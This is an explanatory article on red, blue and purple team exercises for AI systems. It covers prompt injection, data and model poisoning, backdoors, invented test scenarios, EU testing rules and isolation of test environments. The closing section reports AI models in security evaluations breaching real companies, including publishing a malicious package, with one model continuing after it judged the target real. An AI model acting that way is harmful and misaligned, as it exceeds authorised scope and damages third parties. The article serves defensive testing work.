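# Purple teaming and red teaming for AI systems: joint exercises and restoring models between tests

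## What are red, blue and purple teams, and what is different about testing an AI system?

Red teaming means testing a system by having people attack it, with permission, as a real adversary would. The attackers are the red team. The blue team protects the system, detects attacks and responds to them. When the two teams share what they do and see while the test is running, the test is a purple exercise. All three terms were used for ordinary computer networks before companies and governments applied them to artificial intelligence (AI), where they fit less well.

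### The teams and the tests

The team colours come from the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces them to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used the same colours in its Cold War simulations, with red for the Soviet Union. According to the paper, the US National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s, when it had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems.

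The glossary entry *red team*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a red team as a group authorised and organised to emulate a potential adversary's attack on an enterprise. The team aims to demonstrate both the impact of a successful attack and what works for the defenders, so the definition assumes that somebody is defending the enterprise.

The University at Albany (2019) defines a penetration test as security testing in which evaluators mimic real attacks to find ways round the security features of an application, system or network. A red team exercise also examines the organisation's ability to defend itself, according to the security control reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CA-8(2) Penetration Testing*. For example, a penetration tester who gets into a payroll database can report the hole and stop, but a red team also wants to know whether anyone noticed,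 how long it took them and what they did about it.

The people who should notice an attack mostly work in security operations, where they watch logs and alerts day to day and handle incidents. They are the core of most blue teams. EU Delegated Regulation 2025/1190, which governs tests of this kind at financial firms, lists the security operation centre among the blue team's tasks, along with IT infrastructure, the helpdesk and incident management. Its definition of the blue team, as given in Springlex's *Article 1 Definitions* (2025), also requires that these staff do not know about the test. The regulation calls this "threat-led penetration testing", so not everyone distinguishes a penetration test from a red team test. NIST's glossary entry *Red Team Blue Team Approach* also uses "blue team" in nearly the opposite of its usual sense, for a group that examines a customer's network, often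 before any red team arrives, and recommends fixes.

The EU regulation defines purple teaming as a collaborative testing activity that involves both the testers and the blue team. Read strictly, this means the blue team stops being unaware of the test, one of its defining features, as soon as the purple part begins. The European Central Bank's (ECB's) *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025), written for a framework of covert tests on financial firms, treats purple teaming as a "collaborative way of working" that testers and defenders adopt at set points. It can be anything from a discussion round a table to a technical test. Both groups keep their roles but change how they behave, and the ECB warns that defenders fresh from a covert test may find it hard to drop a defensive attitude. The *ART Purple Team Guide* (2026) from the Dutch central bank (DNB) also describes purple teaming as a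 phase of a test, with two variants, despite the word "team" in its title. The term more often refers to something two existing teams do together for a while than to a standing team, though some organisations may well have one.

### Two meanings of "AI red teaming"

In AI, people use "red teaming" for two different activities. One is probing a model's outputs. Testers write prompts to a large language model (LLM, the kind of model behind chatbots), or have another model write them, and record the answers that are harmful or wrong. Majumdar and colleagues call this micro-level or model red teaming. Testers do it to find the limits of what the model can do, produce edge cases, and discover risks before the model goes into use. The result is typically a collection of prompts and bad answers.

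The other activity is attacking the whole system that contains the model, including the data pipeline, the tools the model can call, the user accounts and the servers. This is closer to what a security professional would expect "red teaming" to mean. It falls under what Majumdar and colleagues call macro-level or system red teaming, a much wider category that covers seven stages, from inception to retirement, and includes asking whether the problem needs AI at all. The parts that matter most for security come in the middle. During development, testers look at third-party libraries and at whether someone could modify a model file without authorisation. At deployment, they check how updates reach users and whether the rollback procedure works.

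Majumdar and colleagues argue that current practice concentrates on the model and neglects the system around it. They draw on the literature and do not count exercises, so they cannot show how lopsided practice is. But the term "red teaming" is loose enough to cover testing either one. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines AI red teaming as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, including undesirable behaviour and risks of misuse. So when a company announces that it has red teamed a model, readers cannot tell whether its testers did anything besides enter prompts.

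The definition also doesn't include a defender, so the older terms fit less well here. A tester who probes a model's outputs often has nobody to evade. The findings go to engineers, who may retrain the model or adjust its instructions, and nobody asks whether anyone would have spotted the attack.

Even in a test of the whole system, it is often unclear who the blue team is. Security operations staff are the usual candidates, but a prompt that bypasses a model's restrictions can look like an ordinary customer request in the logs. Majumdar and colleagues point out that incident procedures written for conventional IT may be inadequate for AI failures, because it takes specialist knowledge to tell whether a strange output is a security, reliability or safety problem. Model builders, the engineers who prepare the data and train, adapt and deploy the model, have much of that knowledge (some colour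 schemes assign them yellow). Security operations staff can block an account, but tracing an odd answer to a bad batch of training data is work for the model builders, who in most companies do not think of themselves as defenders. Majumdar and colleagues recommend a dedicated blue team that works with the red team until the system is retired, which suggests that AI projects generally lack one.

### The parts an attacker can reach

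In an assistant that answers employees' questions from company files, the model is only one of the parts a red team could attack.

- The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. An attacker may try to copy them or, with enough access, to alter them. Developers often build on a model from another company, so the weights can also arrive already altered.
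- The training data includes both the huge body of text for the initial training and the smaller sets for fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task. Some large datasets are really lists of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can buy some of the domains on such a list and replace what is there.
- The document store is the collection that the system searches when a question comes in. It puts the passages it finds into the model's input, an arrangement known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Anyone who can edit a document in the store can put words in front of the model.
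- Agent memory exists where the model works as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser. It consists of notes that the agent keeps from one step or session to the next and reads again later.
- Input and output filters screen requests and answers for harmful content. Many are themselves language models. Vassilev and colleagues warn that they too are open to attack, and that their failures may coincide with those of the model they are supposed to guard.
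- The ordinary software is everything that joins these parts together: web servers, login systems, code libraries, connections to email or databases.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leaves attacks on the platform to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. A red team that worked from this list alone would miss a stolen administrator password. Using only a conventional list, it would miss a weakness particular to language models. Instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, so a sentence in a retrieved file can act as a command. The taxonomy compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form.

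### Attacks that change the target, and attacks that do not

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by whether they happen during training or after deployment, and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For anyone who plans to run several attacks in a row on the same system, it matters more whether each attack changes the system. The table takes its definitions from Vassilev and colleagues, except in the last row. The answers in the right-hand column follow from how each attack works and are not part of NIST's taxonomy.

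| Attack | What the attacker does | What is different afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Modifies an input so that a deployed model misclassifies it or misbehaves | Nothing in the model |
| Direct prompt injection, including many jailbreaks | As the user, enters text that overrides the designer's instructions or gets round restrictions | Weights the same; the conversation, and any memory the system keeps, may differ |
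| Indirect prompt injection | Plants instructions in a document or web page that the model will read | Weights the same; the planted text stays where it is |
| Model extraction | Learns details of the model's architecture or parameters, usually by querying it | Nothing in the model; the attacker knows more |
| Data poisoning | Inserts or modifies training examples | The training data, and the weights of any model trained on it |
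| Model poisoning | Alters the model's parameters or the training process | The weights |
| Tampering with filters or other software | Edits settings or code | Whatever the attacker edited |

Evasion is the clearest example of an attack that leaves the model unchanged. Researchers have altered stop signs, for instance, so that a vision model took them for speed limit signs. Model extraction also leaves the target unchanged, but Vassilev and colleagues note that it is often a step towards other attacks, since an attacker who knows the weights can mount stronger ones. If the same red team runs the next test, it will know more than it did the first time, and nothing done to the model will undo that.

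Poisoning is different because its purpose is to change the target. The best-known form is the backdoor, planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. The NIST taxonomy gives the first example as BadNets, from 2017. Its inventors added a small patch to some of the images in a training set and changed the labels of those images to a class they chose. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. Further training does not necessarily remove a backdoor. The taxonomy cites work in which backdoors in a pre-trained model persisted after later users fine-tuned it, and other work in which they persisted through additional safety training.

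NIST limits poisoning to the training stage, so under its definition an attacker who plants a hostile instruction in the document store has carried out an indirect prompt injection. Other writers use the term more broadly, and NIST's own reference list includes a paper on "knowledge poisoning" of retrieval systems. The broader meaning, corrupting what a system learns from or retrieves so that its later behaviour changes, is more useful for testers. A planted file can keep affecting answers to other people's questions until someone finds and deletes it, and the next person to ask a question cannot tell whether the file or the model's weights caused a bad answer.

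Whether an attack changes the target also depends on how the target works. A crafted prompt leaves no trace in a chatbot that stores nothing between conversations, but it may still be in the memory of an agent that saves notes a week later. Some systems even learn from the inputs they receive in operation, so a misleading input can poison their training. Vassilev and colleagues describe attack detectors for industrial control systems, which operators often retrain on data from the running plant because the plant's normal signals drift. An attacker who mimics the signals of corrupted sensors while operators are collecting that data can cause the retrained detector to ignore a real attack later.

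Conventional tests also leave things behind, such as a new account or a program on a server, but testers who keep good notes can delete them. A change to the weights, such as a backdoor, is harder to reverse because training spreads it across a great many numbers. According to Vassilev and colleagues, engineers who want to remove the influence of particular training data exactly have to retrain the model from scratch or from an earlier saved copy. Approximate methods take less computation but give weaker guarantees that the influence is gone.

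Suppose a red team poisons a model's fine-tuning data on Monday. On Tuesday it tries 100 jailbreak prompts on the resulting model, and 40 succeed. The poisoning may have made the model easier to jailbreak, made it harder, or had no effect, and the team can't tell which from this result. The result also describes a model that no customer has used. This effect of an earlier attack on a later result is called carry-over. To avoid it, engineers need a saved version of the model and its environment that they can restore before each new attack.

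## Why bring attackers, defenders and model builders together, and what is lost?

In conventional security, a purple exercise has two parties, the attackers and the defenders. The proposal for AI systems adds the model builders, who are often the only people able to explain what a model did or to change it. But defenders who know about an attack can't show that they would have noticed it, and attackers who work closely with the people whose system they are testing may lose some independence. Financial regulators in the EU faced much the same conflict in tests of banks, and they address it by putting a covert test first and the joint work afterwards.

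### From the colour wheel to the triangle

The idea of bringing in builders comes from ordinary software. Wright (2017), in *Orange Is the New Purple*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, assigned software developers the colour yellow. She described purple teaming as security teams working together, which left out the people who write the code. On her slides, developers aim for a short time to market, correct software and few defects, while security staff want to prove that a system is protected and to document everything. Wright proposed pairing developers with attackers (orange) and with defenders (green). She added that neither pairing had to be a formal activity.

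According to *The InfoSec Color Wheel with Jasmine Henry* (Miller, 2022), Louis Cremen extended this scheme into the InfoSec Colour Wheel, which has seven teams. *Color Teams for Machine Learning Development* (Kalin, Noever and Ciolino, 2021) then applied the wheel to machine learning, with the model builders as the yellow team. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) uses a simpler build-attack-defend triangle, with one group at each corner. In this triangle, mixed colours such as orange and green are flows of information between the groups, not separate teams.

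| Colour | Wright | Kalin and colleagues | Harguess and Ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | Attackers and defenders improve coverage and detection | A team that turns attack results into defences for models and datasets | Attackers pass findings to defenders |
| Orange | Attackers teach builders to think about threats | A team that trains builders and sets up safer development processes | Attackers pass findings to builders |
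| Green | Defenders and builders improve logging, detection and forensics | A team that builds robust models from what the purple and orange teams have worked out | Builders give defenders documentation and news of updates |

The term "green team" has changed meaning the most. A company that set up a green team on Wright's plan would get better logs, but one that followed the plan of Kalin and colleagues would get better training practices and perhaps no improvement in its logs.

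An exercise with all three groups covers every side of the triangle, so "purple" strictly names only one side of it. The wheel has no better term, because white, which would be the natural name for all the colours together, is Cremen's name for the activities that support the three basic teams, as Ordina's *The Color Wheel of Information Security* explains. A joint exercise also needs more communication than the triangle shows. Harguess and Ward describe each flow in one direction, with attackers reporting what they found. To improve a detection during the exercise, defenders also have to tell the attackers what they saw, and builders may have to tell them how the system works.

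Kalin and colleagues proposed this arrangement but did not test it, so none of this shows that it improves security. The case for it rests on four claims about how AI systems differ from other software, and some support it better than others.

### Flaws that nobody can patch

Engineers can often fix a hole in conventional software with a small code change. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a position paper mostly by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, including its Software Engineering Institute, argues that many of the best-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix. Its main example is the use of altered inputs to make image classifiers give wrong answers, a problem that researchers have studied for more than a decade with little progress.

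If a flaw can't be fixed, the organisation can still limit what the model can reach, watch for attempts to exploit the flaw, or make attacks harder. Suppose an assistant reads customers' files and can send email, and a red team shows that a sentence hidden in a file can make it send data to a stranger. The company could take away the email tool, require an employee to approve each message, or raise an alert whenever the assistant writes to a new address after reading an outside file. One decent reason to bring the three groups together is that the builders know which of these options would ruin the product, the defenders know whether they could keep up with the alerts, and the attackers can try to get round each option that afternoon.

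But permanent flaws also exist outside AI, as Sinha and colleagues point out. Spectre is a class of weaknesses in modern processors that engineers consider impossible to patch in general. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic, is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. In such cases the industry patches particular exploits where it can, adds safeguards that make attacks harder, and relies on several layers of defence. AI systems differ from conventional systems in how many of these flaws they have, so the flaws alone don't show that AI needs a new kind of exercise. Sinha and colleagues instead want AI red teams and conventional red teams to merge, and they want designers to stop relying on a perfectly secure model.

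One of their recommendations does matter for joint exercises. They advise testers to treat an unpatchable weakness as a class and to report each working attack within it as a separate vulnerability. Without this distinction, participants can mistake blocking individual attacks for fixing the underlying weakness. If builders and defenders block all 40 jailbreak prompts that the red team brought, they have closed 40 vulnerabilities, but the class of jailbreaks remains open.

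### Repairs that only builders can make

Where a repair is possible, it may take new data or a new round of training. Kalin and colleagues write that a security patch in machine learning "may look a lot like a new model". Somebody has to find the cause of the bad behaviour, correct or add training examples, retrain the model, check that it still does its normal work, and deploy it again, and security operations staff can do almost none of this.

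The repair may also make the product worse. Kalin and colleagues think performance and defence typically conflict, so a model that resists attacks better may be slower or less accurate. If a fix would push the model below its performance targets, they would leave it out and refer the attack to a review board as a known risk. Defenders don't know how much the fix would reduce performance, so they can't make that judgement without the builders.

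All this proves only that builders must receive the findings, and a written report could deliver those without the builders attending the exercise. Retraining a large model can easily take longer than the exercise, in which case the attackers could not test the retrained model before they left, even if the builders attended.

Having builders in the room helps more with diagnosis. When the assistant gives a strange answer, a builder can look up which version of the model was running, which documents it had retrieved and whether a filter changed the text. A month later, the model and the documents may have changed. Builders can also make small repairs at once, such as a stricter filter setting or a new instruction to the model, and ask the attackers to try again. Microsoft has worked in repeated rounds of attack and repair, though over longer periods than a single exercise. A joint exercise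 can realistically produce a diagnosis, a temporary control and a request for retraining.

### Logs that do not show the attack

Harguess and Ward argue that conventional security tools often miss subtle evasion because nobody can see clearly how a model reaches its output. In their example, customers query a model over the internet. The blue team limits the query rate, logs queries and looks for unusual patterns. The red team sends repeated queries to reconstruct training data or draw out sensitive answers. The rate limit will stop a clumsy attacker, but the same queries spread over 200 accounts and three weeks could look like ordinary customer traffic.

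Defenders may miss an attack because the system does not record enough to reveal it. An ordinary web server's log holds the time, the visitor's address, the page and whether the request succeeded. To recognise an instruction hidden in a document, an analyst would also need the passages the system retrieved, the full input to the model, the tools it then called and the filters' decisions. Usually only the builders can make the system record these. Wright's green team was meant to build better visibility into important functions and close gaps in detection. Ordina adds that builders may know of ways to connect to a system that the blue team has never heard of, and that the two groups can easily settle which logs would be useful once they meet.

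Of the four arguments, this one involves all three groups the most. The attackers produce the event and tell the defenders exactly when it happened. The defenders look for it, and if they find nothing, the builders can say whether the system recorded it. In a covert test, the defenders may not respond to the same attack, and there could be several reasons. The system may have recorded nothing, it may have recorded the event without raising an alert, or an analyst may have closed the alert as a false alarm. The first problem requires new code from the builders, the second a new detection rule, and the third better training for the analysts.

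This argument has several weaknesses. The teams could keep the attack secret and work out the reasons for the silence together afterwards. Some gaps are also so obvious that nobody needs an attack to find them. If the builders know that the system discards retrieved passages after each answer, an hour's discussion will reveal this with far less effort. Harguess and Ward also do not measure how often defenders miss attacks on models, so the size of the problem is a matter of judgement.

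### An attack that goes through the network into training

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine a foreign intelligence service attacking a company that makes a coding assistant. In this scenario, set in 2028, the spies trick employees into giving up their passwords, get into the company's internal systems, and study the filters that remove bad examples from the training data. They flood public code repositories with poisoned examples that the filters will let through, and wait for the next training run. The resulting assistant plants subtle security bugs only in code that looks American.

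Breaking into a company and poisoning its model take different skills. Banerjee and Aarne write that conventional red teams are good at break-ins but typically know little about attacks on machine learning, while machine learning specialists may lack the skills of state hackers. Published work shows the same division. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 69 papers about conventional red teams and 99 about AI red teams. None of the papers on conventional teams described an attack on an AI component, and none of those on AI teams reported scanning a network or exploiting ordinary software. Companies keep much of their testing private, so practice may be less divided than the literature, but the absence of any such cases in either group still suggests a real division.

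Banerjee and Aarne conclude that the specialists should work separately, because people with deep knowledge of both fields are rare. They recommend two programmes run by the US government. In one, teams from the intelligence agencies would try to reach training data, computing clusters and development systems. In the other, specialist firms would start from an assumed level of access and try to corrupt a model. Each group could do what it is good at without waiting for the other.

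The weakness of this plan is that neither programme tests the whole attack. Suppose the agency team manages to read the training data but not change it, while the specialist firm assumes it can change the data freely. Both reports may be accurate, but the company still won't know whether the whole attack would work. Sinha and colleagues point out that parts that are secure on their own can be insecure in combination, and they propose a red team that includes both network and AI experts.

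A red team can have mixed expertise without including the model's builders, so the argument from expertise mostly supports having better attackers. Builders add knowledge of the training process, which saves the attackers time. Banerjee and Aarne would give red teams this kind of help at the start, including full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time, and remove it in later rounds. This shows the organisation the least protection its defenders need to detect and block the attack. In published auditing trials, testers' access also affected what they found. Some poisoning requires no break-in, because anyone can put text on a public website, and the argument does not apply to those attacks.

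### What a joint exercise gives up

The most obvious loss is surprise. According to the preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), the EU's detailed rules for covert tests of financial firms, secrecy is needed because security staff who know about a test are likely to be more observant than on a normal working day, which would alter the outcome. In a joint exercise, staff know much more than the fact that a test is happening. If an attacker announces at two o'clock that he is about to query the model for training data, and an analyst finds the queries at five past, the organisation has learned that its logs contain them, but not whether the night shift would have opened the alert, among several hundred others, without warning.

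Joint exercises are nevertheless better at revealing gaps than at showing that defences work. If defenders know what is coming, look for it and still can't find it, colleagues who suspect nothing would hardly do better, so a miss is strong evidence of a gap. A detection is only weak evidence of protection, because the defenders knew what to look for. Reporting only the number of attacks detected in a purple exercise therefore leaves out the more reliable results.

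Builders may also steer the test away from weak points, even when acting in good faith. An engineer who says that attacking the document store is pointless, because the company will replace it next quarter, may be right, but the store still goes untested. Builders also have deadlines, and a serious finding can mean months of extra work for them. Before any red team test, the organisation and the attackers agree on rules of engagement, which set the scope, the assumed attacker and the limits. Sinha and colleagues note that these choices affect the results, and they give the organisation the task of defining the scope. The organisation therefore already influences the test, and including builders makes that influence stronger and more detailed. Nobody seems to have measured how often builders steer tests away from weak points. As a safeguard, the red team could keep the final decision on scenarios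 and report every scenario dropped at the builders' request, with their reason.

The red team can also lose its independence slowly. Kalin and colleagues see an advantage in people belonging to more than one team and training in each other's jobs, and Wright recommends an open door between attackers and builders. She expects the red team to find the same bugs less often over time. That could mean the builders have stopped making those mistakes, or that the attackers have come to share the builders' assumptions and no longer try certain attacks. Occasional tests by an outside team can help show which is true.

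### How the EU arranges it for financial firms

The main reply to these objections is to run both a covert test and a joint exercise, with the covert test first. The EU requires this of large financial firms under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025 (ECB, 2025). Firms that their authorities select must undergo a threat-led penetration test of the live systems behind their critical functions at least every three years, according to Advisera's copy of the law, *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*. Authorities can ask a firm to test more or less often.

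The method predates the delegated regulation. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes the framework for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming (TIBER-EU). Firms had completed more than 75 tests under it by August 2022, according to the ECB's *Publication of TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Best Practices* (2022). The European Commission based the delegated regulation on TIBER-EU. It published the regulation on 18 June 2025, and the regulation took effect 20 days later. The EU's official database of laws lists it as in force.

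A test starts with a small control team inside the firm that knows about the test and manages it. An outside company studies who might attack the firm and proposes scenarios. The head of the control team selects at least three, of which at most one may be based on an imagined future threat instead of current intelligence. The red team then attacks for at least 12 weeks. If it gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as an account on an internal network, so that the test also covers the later steps of the attack. The blue team does not know about the test. If someone detects the attackers, the control team must propose a way to continue in secret, which the authority's test managers must approve.

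Sometimes a test can no longer be kept secret from the defenders. They may have called the police, a real attack may have started in the same week, or they may be about to shut down a payment system to stop what they think are criminals. The ECB advises control teams to try other options first, such as a pause or a cover story about a local penetration test. As a last resort, and with the authority's prior approval, the firm can continue with "limited purple teaming", which counts towards the 12 weeks. In one version, called catch-and-release, the defenders keep hunting, but when they find something suspicious they ask the red team over a dedicated channel whether it belongs to the test. If it does, they can unblock the account or machine and let the attack continue. Their detections still show some skill, though the defenders now know there is something to find.

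The joint work comes after the attack. The control team tells the blue team that a test has taken place, and the red team has four weeks to deliver its report. The blue team writes its own report. Both teams then replay the test, going through what each side did, and the control team also runs a purple exercise on topics that they choose together. These can include weaknesses found during the test and questions the attackers had no chance to explore. Older guidance, reproduced in *Purple teaming in the closure phase*, required only the replay but highly recommended the purple exercise. Under the current regulation, firms must do both within ten weeks of the end of the attack. The blue team has the same ten weeks to write its report, which everyone should have before the replay, so a blue team that used all its time would leave none for the joint work.

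This order protects the evidence about detection, because the defenders have either noticed the attack or missed it before anyone tells them about it. The replay can then show why. To keep tests independent, the regulation also requires firms to use external testers for every third test, and a team that mixes internal and external testers counts as internal. The threat intelligence provider must always be external, and the staff it assigns may not do blue team work for the firm at the same time. Firms that use their own testers need a policy on conflicts of interest. The defenders can't influence the covert phase because they don't know about it.

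### Where the sequence fits AI less well

The regulation has no separate role for model builders. Its definition of purple teaming names only the testers and the blue team. But the blue team can include staff of suppliers and "any other party deemed relevant". So although the regulation doesn't suggest it, a bank could probably bring in the engineers who built its fraud detection model, even if they work for an outside supplier.

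Poisoning is harder to test. A firm learns about its defences from a covert test because the test runs on live systems, with real staff and traffic. But a red team that poisoned a live model would change the answers customers receive, possibly for weeks. The European Commission bans testers from modifying a firm's data and systems in an uncontrolled way, and requires them to remove backdoors and other malware afterwards. Removing a backdoor from a model's weights could mean retraining the model. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an attack on a real training run could corrupt the model irreversibly and waste millions of dollars in computing, so they want such exercises to use isolated clusters and copies of the training process. They admit that this makes the exercises less realistic, and they aren't sure whether the exercises would still be realistic enough.

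Testing on a copy also makes it harder to surprise the defenders. Security operations staff may not watch an isolated test cluster, and if asked to, they will guess why. A firm can partly solve this by splitting the attack at the point where damage would begin. The red team works covertly on the live network until it could change the training data, proves this with a harmless marker file, and stops. Later, all three groups continue the attack on a copy, starting with the same access the red team gained. The firm learns from the covert part whether anyone noticed the intrusion, and from the joint part what an intruder could have done to the model. It still won't know whether its staff would notice a poisoned model in daily use.

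Running the covert test before the joint exercise can also be wrong for a particular organisation. A company that keeps no record of what its model reads already knows that its defenders would miss hidden instructions, and a covert test could take 12 weeks to confirm this. It would do better to hold a joint exercise first, add the missing logs, and run a covert test some months later to see whether anyone uses them. The defenders will have learned about one kind of attack, but they won't know when the next one is coming or what it will be. DORA's order suits banks that already have a working security operation, and authorities can consider a firm's maturity when they decide whether it must take part.

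### The two forms compared

The two forms are hardest to compare on the resources they need. The ECB says only that a TIBER test involves considerable time, cost and effort. Under the regulation, an external red team normally needs a manager with at least five years of experience and two more testers with at least two years each, and the attack alone lasts about three months. A joint exercise can be much shorter, but it takes people from three groups away from their work at once. Kalin and colleagues expect the builders to be the bottleneck in their scheme. They list computing time, graphics processor time and staff time separately among the resources needed to defend a model, but give no figures.

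| | Covert red team test | Purple exercise with model builders |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Would we notice and stop this attack on an ordinary day? | Which steps of this attack work, what traces do they leave, and what would stop them? |
| Secrecy | The defenders do not know; only the control team, senior management, the testers, the intelligence provider and the authority do (EU rules) | Everyone taking part knows, though the attackers can hold back details or timing |
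| Participants | Red team, control team and unsuspecting blue team; under EU rules also a threat intelligence provider and test managers from the authority | Red team, blue team, model builders and someone to run the exercise |
| Output | A record of how far the attackers got and what the defenders did about it | Tested detections, a list of missing logs, probable causes, and repairs tried on the spot or ordered for later |
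| Cost | At least 12 weeks of attack under EU rules, plus preparation and reports; risk to live systems | Working time from three groups at once; computing for copies of the system and for any retraining |

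## How is an exercise run, one scenario at a time?

A purple exercise on an AI system repeats the same cycle for each attack. The participants choose a threat, write it up as a scenario, agree on the rules of engagement, and measure how the system behaves before anyone attacks it. The red team then attacks, while the blue team records what it sees and contains the damage. The model builders try a repair, the red team repeats the attack, and the builders restore the system so the next scenario can begin.

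First-hand accounts of such exercises on AI systems are hard to find, so anyone planning one has to assemble the procedure from conventional purple team practice and guides to AI testing. The closest to such an account is *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. It describes playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against companies' chatbots. The playbooks' code lets a team choose which model to attack, and MITRE plans to release it publicly. Cunningham and Dotter give no results from running it.

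An example with an invented company and invented numbers shows how the cycle works. The company's help-desk assistant answers employees' IT questions from a store of help articles, which any employee can edit. An input filter screens each question for hostile text. Once a month, the builders fine-tune the model on conversations that employees rated as helpful.

### Who does what

*Empowering Cybersecurity Collaboration through PTEF* describes the security company SCYTHE's framework for conventional purple exercises. For each attack, a coordinator first presents the adversary and the technique, and everyone discusses which controls should stop or reveal it. The red team then carries out the attack while sharing its screen. The blue team follows its usual process to detect and respond, and shares its screen to confirm what it found. SCYTHE's *Purple Team Exercise Framework V4* announces a version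 that also covers attacks on machine learning.

In an AI exercise, the model builders join the discussion before the attack and say what they expect the system to do. They help with diagnosis during the attack, and afterwards they repair and restore the system.

The controller keeps the time and the record, and can stop the exercise. This person should not belong to any of the three groups, since attackers want to finish an attack that is going well and builders may want to end one that is embarrassing. At Dutch banks, DNB lets the head of the control team make the decisions and adds a neutral test manager from the central bank, who only advises. In military exercises, neutral people do the scoring. Garside, writing for the software company Elastic, describes an exercise called DCM26, held in February 2026 with over 2,500 people from 29 countries. A "white team" scored the others on keeping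 systems available, detecting attacks, reporting incidents and restoring systems.

A workable rule is that anyone can halt the exercise but only the controller can restart it. The participants should also list beforehand the events that stop it automatically, such as traffic leaving the test network, real personal data in an answer, or a change to a live system.

### From a threat to a written scenario

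The participants choose a threat by asking who might attack the system, through which part, and what they would want. Harguess and Ward suggest starting with an inventory of data sources, training sets, model versions, pipelines and connected applications, which they call an AI bill of materials. For the help-desk assistant, the inventory would show two ways to attack without breaking in, because ordinary employees can edit the articles and rate the conversations.

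MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, gives each technique a name and a number, so two companies that use it can tell whether they tested the same thing. The invented company writes three scenarios.

| | Hostile instruction | False articles | Corrupted fine-tuning batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS technique | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) |
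| Attacker's access | An employee account that can edit articles | An employee account that can edit articles | Several employee accounts that can chat and rate answers |
| Goal | The assistant adds a link of the attacker's choice to its answer | The assistant gives a false phone number for password resets | The assistant waives an identity check when a question contains a rare phrase |
| Expected detection | The input filter blocks the instruction | An analyst notices the edit | A check of the batch reveals odd ratings |
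| An attempt succeeds if | The answer contains the link | The answer contains the false number | The answer waives the check |

The ATLAS names overlap. MITRE D3FEND's *RAG Poisoning* covers planted instructions as well as false information in the data that a retrieval system indexes, and MITRE D3FEND's *Indirect* also covers planted instructions. The hostile instruction therefore fits both names, and the company should record both. It should also record the catalogue's date, because MITRE now updates ATLAS every month and, according to Cunningham and Dotter, recently helped to add or revise more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

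A technique's name doesn't tell defenders what to look for, so the participants have to work out the expected detection themselves. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, links attacks to the files, log entries and other digital traces that a defence could examine, but so far it lists none for these three techniques. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data* also warns that the resulting flaw may be hard to detect.

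### Rules of engagement and isolation

DNB advises participants to agree on the test's scope and limits, timing, communication channels and escalation paths before they start. At the invented company, they would also agree on which articles the red team can edit, how many questions it can send, and how long the blue team has to find each attack.

The most important rule is to keep the attacks away from live systems. Harguess and Ward say that penetration testers usually work in a staging environment or on a replica of the model. In conventional cybersecurity, staff train on practice networks called cyber ranges. Ukwandu, Ben Farah and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Review of Cyber-Ranges and Test-Beds* that virtual machines separate these ranges from operational networks while giving trainees realistic situations. Containers are a lighter alternative, but they share the host computer's operating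 system kernel, so they are usually easier to break out of.

Even on a separate machine, the help-desk assistant could send a hijacked answer to a real employee if its email connection still works, so the builders replace the connection with a dummy. They also replace the personal details in articles and conversations. But each replacement makes the test less realistic. *AI security testing*, a guide from the OWASP AI Exchange, a project of the software security non-profit OWASP, tells testers to use the same model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. A sensible compromise is to keep these the same wherever it is safe and to list every difference next to the results.

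### When isolation failed in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its test isolation had failed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Claude was the attacker in these tests rather than the target, but the same thing could happen in a purple exercise if the red team uses AI agents or if the system under attack can use tools.

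The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines of Anthropic's partner, Irregular, online. Neither company knew, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026).

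Three models were involved. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real internet domain. In four runs it failed to reach the simulated target, found the real company instead, and got in through weak passwords and unprotected entry points. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that the third, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 online targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

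Anthropic called this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the prompts had given the models false information. Telling a model that it has no internet access does not cut its connection. The false information explains much of what happened, but Opus 4.7 carried on after working out that the target was probably real. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the testers must have included the company on purpose.

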